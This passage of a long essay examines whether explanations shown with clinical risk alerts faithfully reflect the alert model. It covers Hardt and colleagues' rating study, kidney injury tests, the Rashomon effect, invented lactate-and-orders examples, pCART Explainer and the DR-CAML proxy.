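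If 60 very high temperatures came from patients who died and 240 from patients who survived, the odds of death are 0.25. If the figures for all other temperatures are 900 and 10,800, the odds are 0.083, and the odds ratio is 3. Hardt and colleagues use "Rothman index" to mean the death rate for a range of values divided by the death rate at the test's average value.

A fast heart rate gets a high odds ratio whether it began an hour ago or last week. The team therefore also tried *time-diffing*, which takes a result's weight and subtracts the highest weight that any result of the same test had before rounds. A heart rate with a weight of 3 both before and after rounds ends up with a weight of zero.

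As a check, a random method picked three recent results from different tests.

### How the raters scored the results

One intensive care doctor and two medical students rated the explanations for 40 alerts, more than 800 individual results in all. They saw each patient's chart up to 12 hours after admission, then the new results the methods had picked, in random order. They judged how likely each result was to indicate that the patient had got worse since rounds.

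The raters answered on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely) and were asked to avoid the middle option. A 5 meant that the signal was clear, even if the danger was small. For example, a rise in lactate from 1.4 to 3 deserved a 5, but a respiratory rate of 32 deserved only a 4 because staff are known to record respiratory rates inconsistently. Hardt and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as correct. A method's precision is the share of its three picks counted as correct, averaged over the patients.

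The results are below, along with those of a separate test on kidney injury.

| Method | What the weights describe | Mortality alerts: precision of the top three (95% interval) | Kidney injury: precision of the top one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | Recurrent network | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |
| Time-restricted odds ratio | Past patients | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Time-diffed odds ratio | Past patients | 0.52 (0.39–0.63) | 0.40 |
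| Time-diffed Rothman index | Past patients | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.44 |
| Smoothed time derivatives | Smoothed network | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) | 0.47 |
| Time-restricted attention | Attention network | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Time-restricted gradients | Recurrent network | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Random choice | Nothing | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |

Temporal integrated gradients scored highest on the mortality alerts, but its lead was too small to show that it is the best method. There were 120 picks per method, three for each of 40 alerts, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.52 is about six picks. The top four methods all did clearly better than random choice, but their intervals overlap almost completely. The other three had higher averages than random choice, but their intervals overlapped with that of random choice.

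Since every method explained the same alerts, comparing the methods patient by patient would have been more sensitive than comparing separate intervals. Hardt and colleagues don't report such a comparison, or how often the raters agreed. Only one of the three raters was a qualified doctor.

Still, the better methods would probably save a doctor some time. Of the three results that temporal integrated gradients picked, an average of about 1.7 were convincing signs of decline, compared with 0.7 of three picked at random.

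### A patient with suspected sepsis

One detailed case in the paper shows the differences between the methods more clearly than the averages do. A patient had presumed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the predicted risk of death rose from 62.3% to 86.2%.

The time-diffed odds ratio picked a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The rater accepted the first two but rejected the oxygen level. None of the three was very new. The temperature had already been 100.8°F, the urine output was already low and the oxygen level was already 100%. Hardt and colleagues suspect that the oxygen level of 100% got a high weight because it is more common in patients on a ventilator, who are generally sicker.

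Temporal integrated gradients picked low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean blood pressure of 74. Neither pressure would require emergency action by itself, but this patient's had been 72 and 95 for several hours, and a drop of that size required an urgent search for the cause. The rater accepted all three results.

The odds ratio was good at finding values that are abnormal for anyone, while temporal integrated gradients found values that were abnormal for this patient. The second method is plausibly better suited to explaining an alert about a change, but the evidence is a single chosen case.

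This patient's risk rose only 1.38-fold, from 62.3% to 86.2%, which would not have triggered the alert rule. The figures may come from an explanation model instead of the alert model, or the patient may not have been among the 40 alerts. Hardt and colleagues don't specify which. If the figures come from an explanation model, the two models disagreed noticeably about how much the patient's risk had risen.

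### What the ratings measure

The raters had no information about how the alert model worked, and nobody asked them about it, so their ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

The odds ratios scored 0.52, even though they come from counts of past deaths and don't describe any alert model. Time derivatives, which account exactly for the rise in a real network's risk, scored 0.40. As with Luo's coverage figures, every rating would have been the same if a different alert model had flagged the same patients.

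Ratings like these can even count against a faithful explanation. Hardt and colleagues found a patient whose tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) was a normal 500 ml but was associated with high risk. This was partly because staff record tidal volume only for patients on a ventilator, but 500 ml was a bad sign even among those patients. Doctors can set a ventilator to deliver either a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, or a fixed pressure, which lets the volume vary. They tend to choose the fixed volume for more serious cases. If an alert model relied on this pattern, an accurate explanation would have to include the tidal volume, and a rater would reasonably mark a normal value as no sign of decline.

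The ratings also don't show whether the reasons have anything to do with the alert. Intensive care patients have many worrying results, and the raters scored explanations only for patients with alerts. A method that is good at finding worrying results might have scored just as well on patients the alert model classified as stable.

It would also help to know how the recurrent network's own estimate changed in the 40 cases, but Hardt and colleagues don't report how often the two models agreed that a patient's risk had risen. Temporal integrated gradients divide up a difference in that network's risk estimate. If the alert model's estimate doubled from 15% to 30% while the network's went from 15% to 16%, the method would still produce three top results, but they would be the main contributors to a change of about one percentage point.

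### The kidney injury task

The team also wanted a test with a known right answer, so they trained models to detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors define by two measurements. Under the version of the definition they used, a patient has it if creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, has risen by at least 0.3 mg/dl in the past 48 hours, or if urine output has been below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour for six hours. The models checked for the condition every three hours but did not have to forecast it. An explanation counted as correct if its top result was any recent creatinine or urine value.

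Temporal integrated gradients again had the highest precision, 0.55 on 100 randomly chosen positive cases, but its lead was again small. With 100 cases, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the time-restricted odds ratio (0.53) and plain gradients (0.52) did about as well. Plain gradients had barely beaten random choice on the mortality alerts, so the ranking of the methods seems to depend a good deal on the task. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, though, because one counts three picks and the other only one.

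This task removes the raters' opinions but still doesn't test faithfulness. It compares the explanation with the definition of the label, assuming that a model that detects kidney injury must be using creatinine and urine. That's likely, but a network could also detect the condition partly from blood urea nitrogen, another waste product on the list of permitted tests. An explanation that correctly reported this would count as wrong. If a patient qualified through creatinine alone, an explanation that named a normal urine reading would still count as right.

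The best method still selected something other than creatinine or urine in 45 of the 100 cases, even though those two measurements determine the answer. The network may have learned the definition imperfectly, or it may have learned the definition and the attributions were wrong. Finding out which would require changing the inputs and running the network again. Either way, we can't learn anything about a separate alert model from this task, because Hardt and colleagues chose the cases by their label, not by an alert.

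### Later work on rises in risk

Researchers have since scored explanations of changing risk against the model that made the predictions. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, explain how a patient's newest measurements altered the prediction:

Δ = f(record with the newest measurements) − f(record without them)

Kim and colleagues use Shapley values to divide Δ among those measurements, with a sign showing whether each one raised or lowered the risk. To score the result, they remove the measurements from the same model's input in order of importance and record how much its prediction changes. They report improvements of up to 62% over earlier methods on MIMIC-III and a set of sepsis records.

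No clinician rated these explanations, so the study lacks the evidence that Hardt and colleagues collected. An explanation could score very well on this measure and still give a doctor three results she finds useless. But the method at least checks the explanation against the right model.

*Delta-XAI*, a later paper from the same group, also questions the idea that recent changes in risk have only recent causes. It treats the difference between two predictions as a single function and applies 14 existing attribution methods to it. For a model that uses a moving window of data, the paper proves that a change in prediction has three parts: the effect of new measurements, a change in the effect of older ones, and the loss of measurements that have dropped out of the window. A high lactate from before rounds might add little to the predicted risk until the blood pressure falls, and then add a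 lot. Temporal integrated gradients would give the old lactate no weight. A doctor who already knows about the lactate may not mind, but the explanation would omit part of why the model's output rose.

The paper also reports that integrated gradients, once adapted to explain changes, can outperform more recent methods. This finding fits Hardt and colleagues' choice of technique and comes from tests of the predicting model rather than from ratings.

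### Would the reasons expose a false alert?

Hardt and colleagues said that only a user study in a clinical setting could determine whether the explanations help with decisions. They added that before any hospital used the explanations, someone would need to make sure that they were reliable and neither misled doctors nor gave them unjustified trust in the alerts. They left for future work how the quality of the model and the quality of the explanation interact, including whether explanations help to identify false alerts.

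Their design makes that last question hard to answer. About a quarter of the randomly chosen results were convincing signs of decline, so a patient with 40 new results might have around ten such signs. A good method needs only three, so it could fill the screen with worrying results almost as easily under a false alert as under a true one, and a doctor would have no reason to doubt either alert.

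The existing ratings could have given a first indication of whether explanations are less convincing when the alert is false. But Hardt and colleagues don't report how many of the 40 patients died, or whether precision was lower for those who survived. Survival is a crude sign of a false alert, since treatment may have saved some of those patients. Still, if the explanations were much less convincing for survivors, a doctor could take a weak explanation as a reason to doubt an alert. If they were equally convincing for both groups, they would make false alerts harder to dismiss.

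## How can a correct alert and a sensible explanation fail to match?

Two models can both be right about a patient for different reasons, so an explanation can be unfaithful even when neither model has made a mistake. The arithmetic for one invented patient shows this.

### A rise in lactate

At morning rounds, both models put a woman's risk of dying in hospital at 0.12. Since then, her doctor has ordered four new tests, which are still pending. A routine repeat lactate test has come back higher than the last one.

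The alert model adds 0.03 for each newly ordered test and 0.01 for the rise in lactate:

0.12 + 4 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.25

The explanation model receives results but not orders, and it gives the lactate far more weight:

0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24

The alert rule requires a risk of at least 0.2 and a 1.5-fold rise, which here means a risk of at least 0.18. Both models' outputs satisfy the rule. The alert fires, and the screen shows "lactate rose". This is true, and most doctors would accept it as a reason for concern. We can test whether it is the reason for this alert by changing the inputs and running both models again.

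| Change to the record | Alert model | Explanation model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25, fires | 0.24, would fire |
| Lactate reset to its earlier value | 0.24, fires | 0.12, would not fire |
| Four orders removed | 0.13, does not fire | 0.24, would fire |

The lactate rise fully accounts for the explanation model's output but contributed almost nothing to the alert. It could not have determined whether the alert fired, however many of the four tests the doctor had ordered. With two tests ordered, the risk is 0.18 without the lactate rise and 0.19 with it. With three, the risk is 0.21 without the rise and 0.22 with it.

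The doctor ordered those tests because she was already worried, so the alert score mostly reflects her own worry. She would have recognised this if the screen had shown "four new tests ordered". Because "lactate rose" looks like independent evidence, she may count her suspicion twice.

### Test orders as a sign of worry

The weights are invented, but real hospital records carry this signal. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with life-threatening disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of physical health) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

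The time of day of a test matters too. Hospitals collect most routine blood samples in the early morning, so a sample taken at another time often means that someone is concerned about the patient. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, the time of day when a laboratory test is ordered predicts death, sometimes better than the result does.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from doctors' actions, without test results or vital signs. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million American hospital stays, using demographic and admission details plus the charges from the first day. Charges record that a patient had a troponin test or a dose of heparin, but not the test's result. The area under the curve for death in hospital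 was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals. It shows that doctors' actions contain much of the predictive information, but not that any particular alert model uses it.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained models on records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to forecast acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They then moved each patient's record to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Predictions based only on the patients' physiology should have stayed about the same, but the predicted risks changed substantially and accuracy fell. Physiology could partly explain these changes, because kidney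 function varies somewhat over the day and the removed tests held some information about the patient. Still, the result is good evidence that these models used the pattern of testing.

Some alert models may depend less on clinicians' orders. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at four American health systems, where its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The range fell only to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluators judged the model against clinicians' recognition of sepsis, as marked by orders for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. So the model often detects sepsis before doctors act on it. This result doesn't show which inputs raise the model's score once those orders are in the record, and an explanation has to cover alerts raised then too.

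Keeping orders out of a model is also difficult because a result exists only if someone ordered the test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system that fills in missing results before making its predictions, and acknowledges that the model still has partial access to the pattern of testing. Hardt and colleagues' explanation network could likewise learn from this pattern, although its explanations could name only results.

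### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Orders and lactate tend to rise together, because patients who are getting worse have both abnormal results and worried doctors. A model can therefore predict well by relying mainly on either. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss, or average error, is within a relative tolerance ε of the best one found:

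loss(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × loss(best model)

Perfectly correlated inputs are the extreme case. If x₁ and x₂ are equal for every patient, then the models 0.1x₁, 0.1x₂ and 0.05x₁ + 0.05x₂ give the same predictions. An attribution method will correctly credit x₁ in the first model, x₂ in the second and both equally in the third. Real inputs are less strongly correlated, so the models give different predictions for an unusual patient who has, say, many new orders and a steady lactate.

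An explanation can sometimes name a different measurement from the one the alert model used without doing harm. Haemoglobin and haematocrit are closely related measures of red blood cells, and Hardt and colleagues narrowed their list of permitted tests partly because doctors prefer one to the other. If the alert model used haematocrit and the screen named haemoglobin, nobody would be misled. It is worse if the model used the doctor's test orders and the screen named the patient's lactate level, because the alert would then seem to be based on the patient's condition when it was based on what the doctor did.

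Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and cover every input. The core of the proof is that if retraining can produce one model in which lactate outranks orders and another in which orders outrank lactate, any fixed ranking of the two must be wrong about one of the models. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They are independent researchers, and their rankings average over many patients instead of explaining one alert, so the percentage is weak evidence about hospital alerts. But the argument applies directly to decoupling. If the alert model and the explanation model rank inputs differently, a ranking that is faithful to the explanation model will be wrong about the alert model.

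*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that SHAP and related methods estimate importance only for the specified model, so a better attribution method won't solve this mismatch. Better prediction won't solve it either. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a model can track a phenomenon reliably without sharing its structure. Their subject is scientific discovery, but the same reasoning applies to two models of the same outcome, which can both predict death very well and have little in common internally.

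The kidney injury study shows how easily such a pair can arise. The researchers trained 15 models, using three types of network and five random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that set a network's starting point) for each. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a normalised measure that combines precision and recall, but the changes to time and tests harmed some much more than others. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any time stamps was just as accurate on ordinary data. A hospital therefore could not have used accuracy to tell which of these models relied on the clock.

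More recent hospital data show similar disagreement in predictions. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five popular kinds of model to predict death among 4,377 covid patients at five Brazilian hospitals. All five had an area under the curve of 0.85 or 0.86, but one model's predictions accounted for only 56% to 80% of the variation in another's, depending on the pair. All five models classified the same 66.5% of test patients correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. At least two models disagreed on the remaining 22%.

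The evidence about what drove the models' predictions is weaker. Breathing rate appeared to influence CatBoost more than the other models, and platelet count appeared to influence LightGBM less, but otherwise the models made errors on patients with broadly similar profiles. An explanation taken from one model might often have been roughly right for another. However, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho compared the models across groups, and a clinician needs an explanation for one patient's alert.

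Models whose predictions agree can still give different explanations. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a study of models that predict from gene activity, cites earlier evidence that models with nearly identical overall performance can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. It concludes that differences in predictions are not a reliable guide to differences in explanations. For the woman with the raised lactate, the two models gave risks of 0.25 and 0.24 but different explanations.

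Some of the apparent conflict may come from the attribution method, though. Hwang, Lee and Rosenblatt (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that SHAP explanations could differ substantially between runs on the same model and case, even when the prediction was confident. Two lists of reasons can therefore differ even if the models rely on the same inputs.

### Different targets, time windows and rules

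Both models have predicted death so far, but a hospital might pair an alert model trained on intensive care transfers with an explanation model trained on deaths. A 24-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, is quite likely to go to intensive care and very likely to survive. The alert model flags him, but the explanation model's estimate barely changes, so any reasons it supplies explain a negligible risk of death.

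An alert and its explanation may fail to match even when the two models' targets have the same name. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tests one model against three official definitions of sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, performance fell slightly for one definition, but the area under the curve did not fall for the other two. So an alert model trained on one definition and an explanation model trained on another could give those orders different weight, even though both would be described as predicting sepsis.

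Different time windows cause a similar problem. Suppose a patient's creatinine doubled four days ago and has stayed high. An alert model that uses data from the whole stay can treat this as a recent kidney injury. But the creatinine looks steady in a three-day window, like the one Hardt and colleagues' explanation models use, so the explanation model will have to attribute the alert to something else.

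Models can also respond to the same decline at different times. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows this outside medicine, using monitors that warn when a language model is about to get stuck repeating itself. Monitors with practically equal areas under the curve gave very different amounts of warning. Keeping only the highest-scoring moment of each response removed almost every early warning but left the area under the curve unchanged. By the same logic, a hospital could choose an explanation model that is as accurate as the alert model but whose risk estimate rises three hours after the alert fires. A clinician who opened the alert immediately would then read reasons from a model whose risk estimate had not yet risen.

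An explanation model that never receives the alert rule also cannot account for the rule's effect on when alerts fire. Under a 12-hour pause like the one at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a patient whose risk stays high after an alert at 8 am may trigger another at 8 pm simply because the pause has expired. A nurse who reads "low blood pressure, fast breathing" under the second alert will naturally assume that something has happened since the first. Exact SHAP values from the alert model would mislead her in the same way, because they describe the score and not the rule.

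### When one model changes

Decoupling has the attraction that one model can be replaced without changing the other, but explanations can then stop being faithful without anyone noticing. Suppose last year's alert model gave the lactate rise 0.12 and ignored orders, exactly like the explanation model. "Lactate rose" was then a faithful explanation. The supplier retrains the alert model, and the new version relies on orders. Since the two signals usually rise together, accuracy and the number of alerts hardly change. The screen still shows "lactate rose", and doctors find it as convincing as before.

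Suppliers update these models, as Epic did with its sepsis model. Judging by the kidney injury networks, even retraining with a new random seed could change what a model relies on.

The hospital can also change while both models stay the same. If a new protocol automatically orders four tests for every patient with a fever, the invented alert model will add 0.12 to each patient's risk, although no doctor has become more worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how alerts could create a loop. A clinician who learns that a patient is at high risk may depart from normal care to find out why, and the records then differ from those used to train the model. In the lactate example, ordering two more tests in response to the alert would raise the risk from 0.25 to 0.31 before any results came back.

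### How much can agreement reveal?

A natural safeguard is to check how often the two models agree. High accuracy guarantees less agreement than one might expect. For yes-or-no predictions, two models disagree about a patient exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so:

disagreement = A's error rate + B's error rate − 2 × share of patients both get wrong

If two models are each 90% accurate and never make the same mistake, they disagree on 10% + 10% = 20% of patients. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 1% of patients and they disagree on 18%. The disagreement falls to zero only if they make all the same mistakes. All five models misclassified 11.5% of the Brazilian patients, which suggests that real models tend to share errors, so disagreement is typically below the 20% maximum.

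Rare alerts create the opposite problem, because agreement can be high even if the explanation model misses every alert. Suppose the alert model flags 50 of 1,000 patients. An explanation model that flags no one agrees with it about the other 950, or 95% of the time. An explanation model that flags 25 of the 50 and 25 other patients also agrees 95% of the time, so the agreement figure is the same whether the explanation model misses half the alerts it has to explain or all of them.

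This makes published agreement figures hard to interpret. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* compares clinical models tuned to different measures of performance. Many differed strongly in their risk estimates for individual patients, yet for most models, more than 70% of the resulting classifications agreed. Without the share of patients each model flagged, it's unclear whether 70% is high or low. The woman with the raised lactate would count as an agreement on any of these agreement measures, since both models' outputs satisfied the rule.

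### False alarms with good reasons, true alarms with wrong ones

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how a model that relies on orders can raise a false alarm. A clinician suspects a serious condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the predicted risk may stay high because the order is still in the record. Suppose this happens with all four tests in the lactate example. If the screen listed the orders, she could dismiss the alert in seconds. Because it shows the lactate instead, she has a plausible reason to keep looking, and may put the patient through more blood tests or a scan to explain a change that contributed 0.01.

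The explanation can also lead a doctor to dismiss a correct alert. Say a colleague on the previous shift ordered the four tests because he suspected internal bleeding, and he was right. The doctor now on duty reads "lactate rose". She knows that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which can raise lactate for a short time, so she reasonably dismisses the alert as false. But the alert would have fired without the rise in lactate, and the screen doesn't show the orders that might have led her to her colleague's suspicion.

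## Does training the explainer on the alerts make it faithful?

Every trained explanation model described so far learned from patients' outcomes. An obvious fix is to train the explanation model on the alert model's output instead, which makes it a *surrogate* or *proxy* of the alert model. If f(x) is the alert model's output for a record x, g(x) is the explanation model's output and y is the patient's outcome, training now aims to bring g(x) close to f(x) rather than to y.

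Alerts and the outcomes they predict can be very different training targets, because most alerts are false alarms. The paediatric Calculated Assessment of Risk and Triage (pCART) gives children on hospital wards a score from 0 to 100. At the University of Chicago, a score of 85 triggers its milder alert. *Predicting transfers to intensive care in children using CEWT* (McCaffery, Carey and colleagues, 2024) found that only 5% of scores at or above that threshold preceded a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. An explainer trained on transfers would treat the other 95% as cases that needed no alert, whereas one trained on the alerts would also learn from these false alarms, which it must do to explain them.

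### pCART Explainer

*Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025) describes an explainer of this kind for pCART. The data came from 39,406 admissions to the American Family Children's Hospital in Madison, Wisconsin, between 2009 and 2020. For each pCART score, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) used the clinical notes from the preceding 12 hours to predict whether pCART had flagged the child as at risk. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the cohort to development, 20% to validation and 20% to a final test.

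The software explains an alert by highlighting the phrases that the transformer weighted most heavily. Examples include "rapid breathing", "fall risk", "distension" (swelling, often of the abdomen) and "grunting", a noise that small children may make when struggling to breathe. The paper describes these phrases as having "excellent face validity", which is a judgment that they look plausible.

However, pCART doesn't read notes. McCaffery and colleagues describe it as a gradient-boosted model (a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) that uses the child's age, vital signs and laboratory results. The omission of notes was partly deliberate. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine podcast *A Novel Machine Learning Model to Predict PICU Transfer* (2022), Anoop Mayampurath, one of pCART's developers, explained that older warning scores for children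 relied on subjective judgments. One nurse might record a child as irritable while another recorded the same child as consolable. His team wanted to know whether raw measurements alone could do better.

The highlighted phrases therefore can't be what pCART used, though at best they correlate with it. "Rapid breathing" is the most favourable example, because respiratory rate was one of pCART's most important inputs. If a nurse wrote that a child was breathing fast, the chart probably contains a high rate, so the phrase may point indirectly to a real reason for the alert. "Grunting" might accompany a need for more oxygen, another important input. "Distension" has no obvious counterpart among pCART's inputs, and "fall risk" might reflect the child's age, weakness or the way a ward fills in its forms.

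Even a phrase that corresponds to an input may not explain why the alert fired now. According to Mayampurath, pCART produces a new score whenever a nurse records vital signs or a laboratory result arrives, typically two or three times in four hours. Two scores four hours apart share eight of their 12 hours of notes. For example, a child may have been breathing fast all day without having had a lactate test. pCART uses the median lactate for similar wards instead, so when a first, high result arrives, the score may rise above the alert threshold. The notes have hardly changed, and the screen could still show "rapid breathing".

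In live use, the notes may also contain reactions to earlier alerts. At the University of Chicago, where pCART went live in March 2021, a nurse whose patient crosses a threshold has to type in what she thinks is happening. An explainer that used that text could present her own guess as a reason for the next alert. The Wisconsin records predate that deployment, so good performance on them wouldn't show whether the problem arises.

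*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, which describes a related score for adults, states that clinicians need insight into the variables driving an individual patient's risk. pCART Explainer doesn't supply those variables. Its paper mostly makes the more modest claim that the phrases provide medical context and could quickly orient a clinician to the child's condition. That seems reasonable, since notes record things that vital signs leave out. But a phrase like "this child is grunting" is useful context whether or not it is related to the score.

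### What a c-statistic of 0.805 leaves open

The paper reports that the explainer distinguished alerts from non-alerts with a c-statistic (area under the curve) of 0.805. This means that if we randomly pick one score that pCART flagged and one that it didn't, the explainer will give the flagged one the higher probability of an alert about 80% of the time. The 0.805 doesn't measure how well either model predicts what happens to the children.

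The c-statistic of 0.805 is well above chance, so the notes clearly contain information about which children pCART flags. But it is an average over pairs, so a nurse looking at a single alert can't tell from it whether the explainer would have flagged that child.

A rough calculation suggests that an explainer with a c-statistic of 0.805 could easily disagree with a large share of the pCART alerts it has to explain. Suppose the explainer's outputs for flagged and unflagged scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and pCART flags 17% of scores, as it did in Chicago at the threshold of 85. If we set the explainer's cut-off so that it also flags 17%, it would flag only about 49% of the scores that pCART flags. The exact figure is unreliable because the real outputs may not follow bell curves and the Wisconsin alert rate may differ.

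The software can also highlight phrases in those cases, but the highlights would come from a model that had classified the child as not at risk.

### Attention as an explanation

There may be a further gap between the phrases and the explainer's own prediction. In the usual form of label-aware attention, the network turns each word i in the notes into a list of numbers hᵢ. It compares this with another list, u, that it has learned for the label "at risk", and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

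aᵢ = exp(u·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·hⱼ)

It then takes a weighted average of the words and turns that into a probability:

p = σ(β · Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ + c)

Here β and c are learned constants, and σ converts the total to a probability, as in logistic regression. The software highlights the words with the largest weights aᵢ. But a word's direct contribution to the total is aᵢ × (β·hᵢ), which depends on β·hᵢ as well as on the weight.

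In an invented example, "grunting" has an attention weight of 0.7 and a value β·h of 0.2, so it contributes 0.14 to the prediction. "Oxygen increased" has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2, so it contributes 0.6. The screen highlights "grunting" because its weight is higher, although "oxygen increased" raised the prediction more than four times as much. Attention weights are also never negative, so a phrase that lowered the predicted risk can be highlighted in the same colour as one that raised it. A transformer mixes information between words before it computes the weights, so the numbers for "grunting" may partly reflect other words in the note.

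*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) summarises a long-running dispute over whether attention explains a model's reasoning faithfully. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention can give misleading explanations that are not faithful to that reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that such explanations are often plausible, even if they are not always faithful. That reply does little to support pCART Explainer, because the doubt is about whether its phrases are faithful, not whether they are plausible.

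### A readable proxy for DR-CAML

Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried a version of the repair that avoids both problems. Their proxy takes the same text as input as the model it explains, and a person can inspect its weights.

The model to be explained, DR-CAML, is a neural network with more than six million parameters. It reads a discharge summary, which describes a patient's hospital stay, and estimates the probability that each of 8,922 billing codes for diagnoses and procedures applies. DR-CAML assigns billing codes rather than raising alerts, but the structure is similar. A model that nobody can interpret produces a probability, and a threshold turns it into a decision.

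The proxy consists of 8,922 linear regressions, one per code. Each predicts the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability from the words in the summary, ignoring their order:

log p(code) ≈ b + Σ w(word) × x(word)

where x(word) records the word's presence or frequency. The training minimises the squared difference from DR-CAML's output, plus a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. The proxy never sees the true codes. To explain a prediction, the software finds the four consecutive words with the highest average weight and shows them with five words on either side.

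The researchers measured faithfulness by how closely the two models' outputs agreed on discharge summaries held back from training. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the true codes, without DR-CAML's predictions. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall into one number, calculated with DR-CAML's yes-or-no decisions as the correct answers.

| Agreement with DR-CAML | Logistic regression trained on true codes | Proxy trained on DR-CAML's outputs |
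|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson) | −0.195 | 0.794 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.036 | 0.498 |
| Area under the curve, averaged over codes | 0.734 | 0.980 |
| Area under the curve, all decisions pooled | 0.936 | 0.995 |
| F1, all decisions pooled | 0.353 | 0.416 |

Training on the outputs clearly improved agreement, but the comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat because the logistic regression was a weak model. Its area under the curve for the true codes, averaged over codes, was only 0.596, compared with 0.901 for the proxy, which was not trained on them. A better model trained on the true codes might also have agreed with DR-CAML more often.

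The logistic regression's results show that a model can score well on agreement while tracking another model's probabilities badly. Its pooled area under the curve was 0.936, although its outputs were negatively correlated with DR-CAML's. Most codes obviously don't apply to a given patient, so a model can get a high score by separating the few plausible codes from thousands of implausible ones. The logistic regression learned nothing from DR-CAML's outputs and still scored higher than pCART Explainer, which got 0.805. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a figure like 0.805 is not strong evidence of close imitation.

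The proxy's F1 scores are also less encouraging. If its precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.416 would mean that it reproduced about 42% of the codes DR-CAML assigned. The researchers applied a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to outputs that are not proper probabilities. A better cut-off might raise the F1 considerably, but they left finding one for future work. The cut-off would matter a lot for alerts, because the explainer has to explain a yes-or-no decision.

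### Were the proxy's explanations convincing?

In an earlier study of DR-CAML, a clinician rated extracts from 100 discharge summaries. Wood-Doughty and colleagues couldn't fully reconstruct which model had produced which extract, so they trained a classifier on the clinician's ratings and used it in the clinician's place. On 99 of the summaries, the classifier rated 65 of the proxy's extracts as informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML's own attention and 35 for the logistic regression.

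This is weak evidence. The classifier matched the clinician's ratings on 67.2% of extracts outside its training data, and on only 60.6% when its training included nothing from the same summary. The clinician had rated about 42% of extracts as informative, so labelling every extract "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time. When the researchers allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges for the proxy (39 to 59) and DR-CAML (34 to 52) overlapped. They conclude that the proxy's explanations are "at least as plausible" as DR-CAML's, but no clinician rated the proxy's extracts in that comparison.

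### Checking agreement on the prediction in question

Wood-Doughty and colleagues accept that no proxy of this sort will be perfectly faithful, and suggest measuring whether it is faithful enough for a given use. They also advise checking whether the two models agree on a high-stakes prediction before using the proxy to explain it.

This takes little effort, and it would help with pCART Explainer too. The software could withhold its phrases whenever the transformer's own estimate was low. By the rough calculation above, about half of the alerts would then have no explanation, which might be useful for a hospital to know before buying the system.

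But agreement on one prediction is only a minimum requirement. The unfaithful explanation for the woman with the raised lactate would have passed this check.

### Why matching outputs don't show matching reasons

Training the explanation model on the alert model's output doesn't by itself make its explanations faithful. If "intubated" and "ventilator" always appear together in a hospital's notes, the explanation model can match the alert model's output perfectly while relying on one word when the alert model relies on the other.

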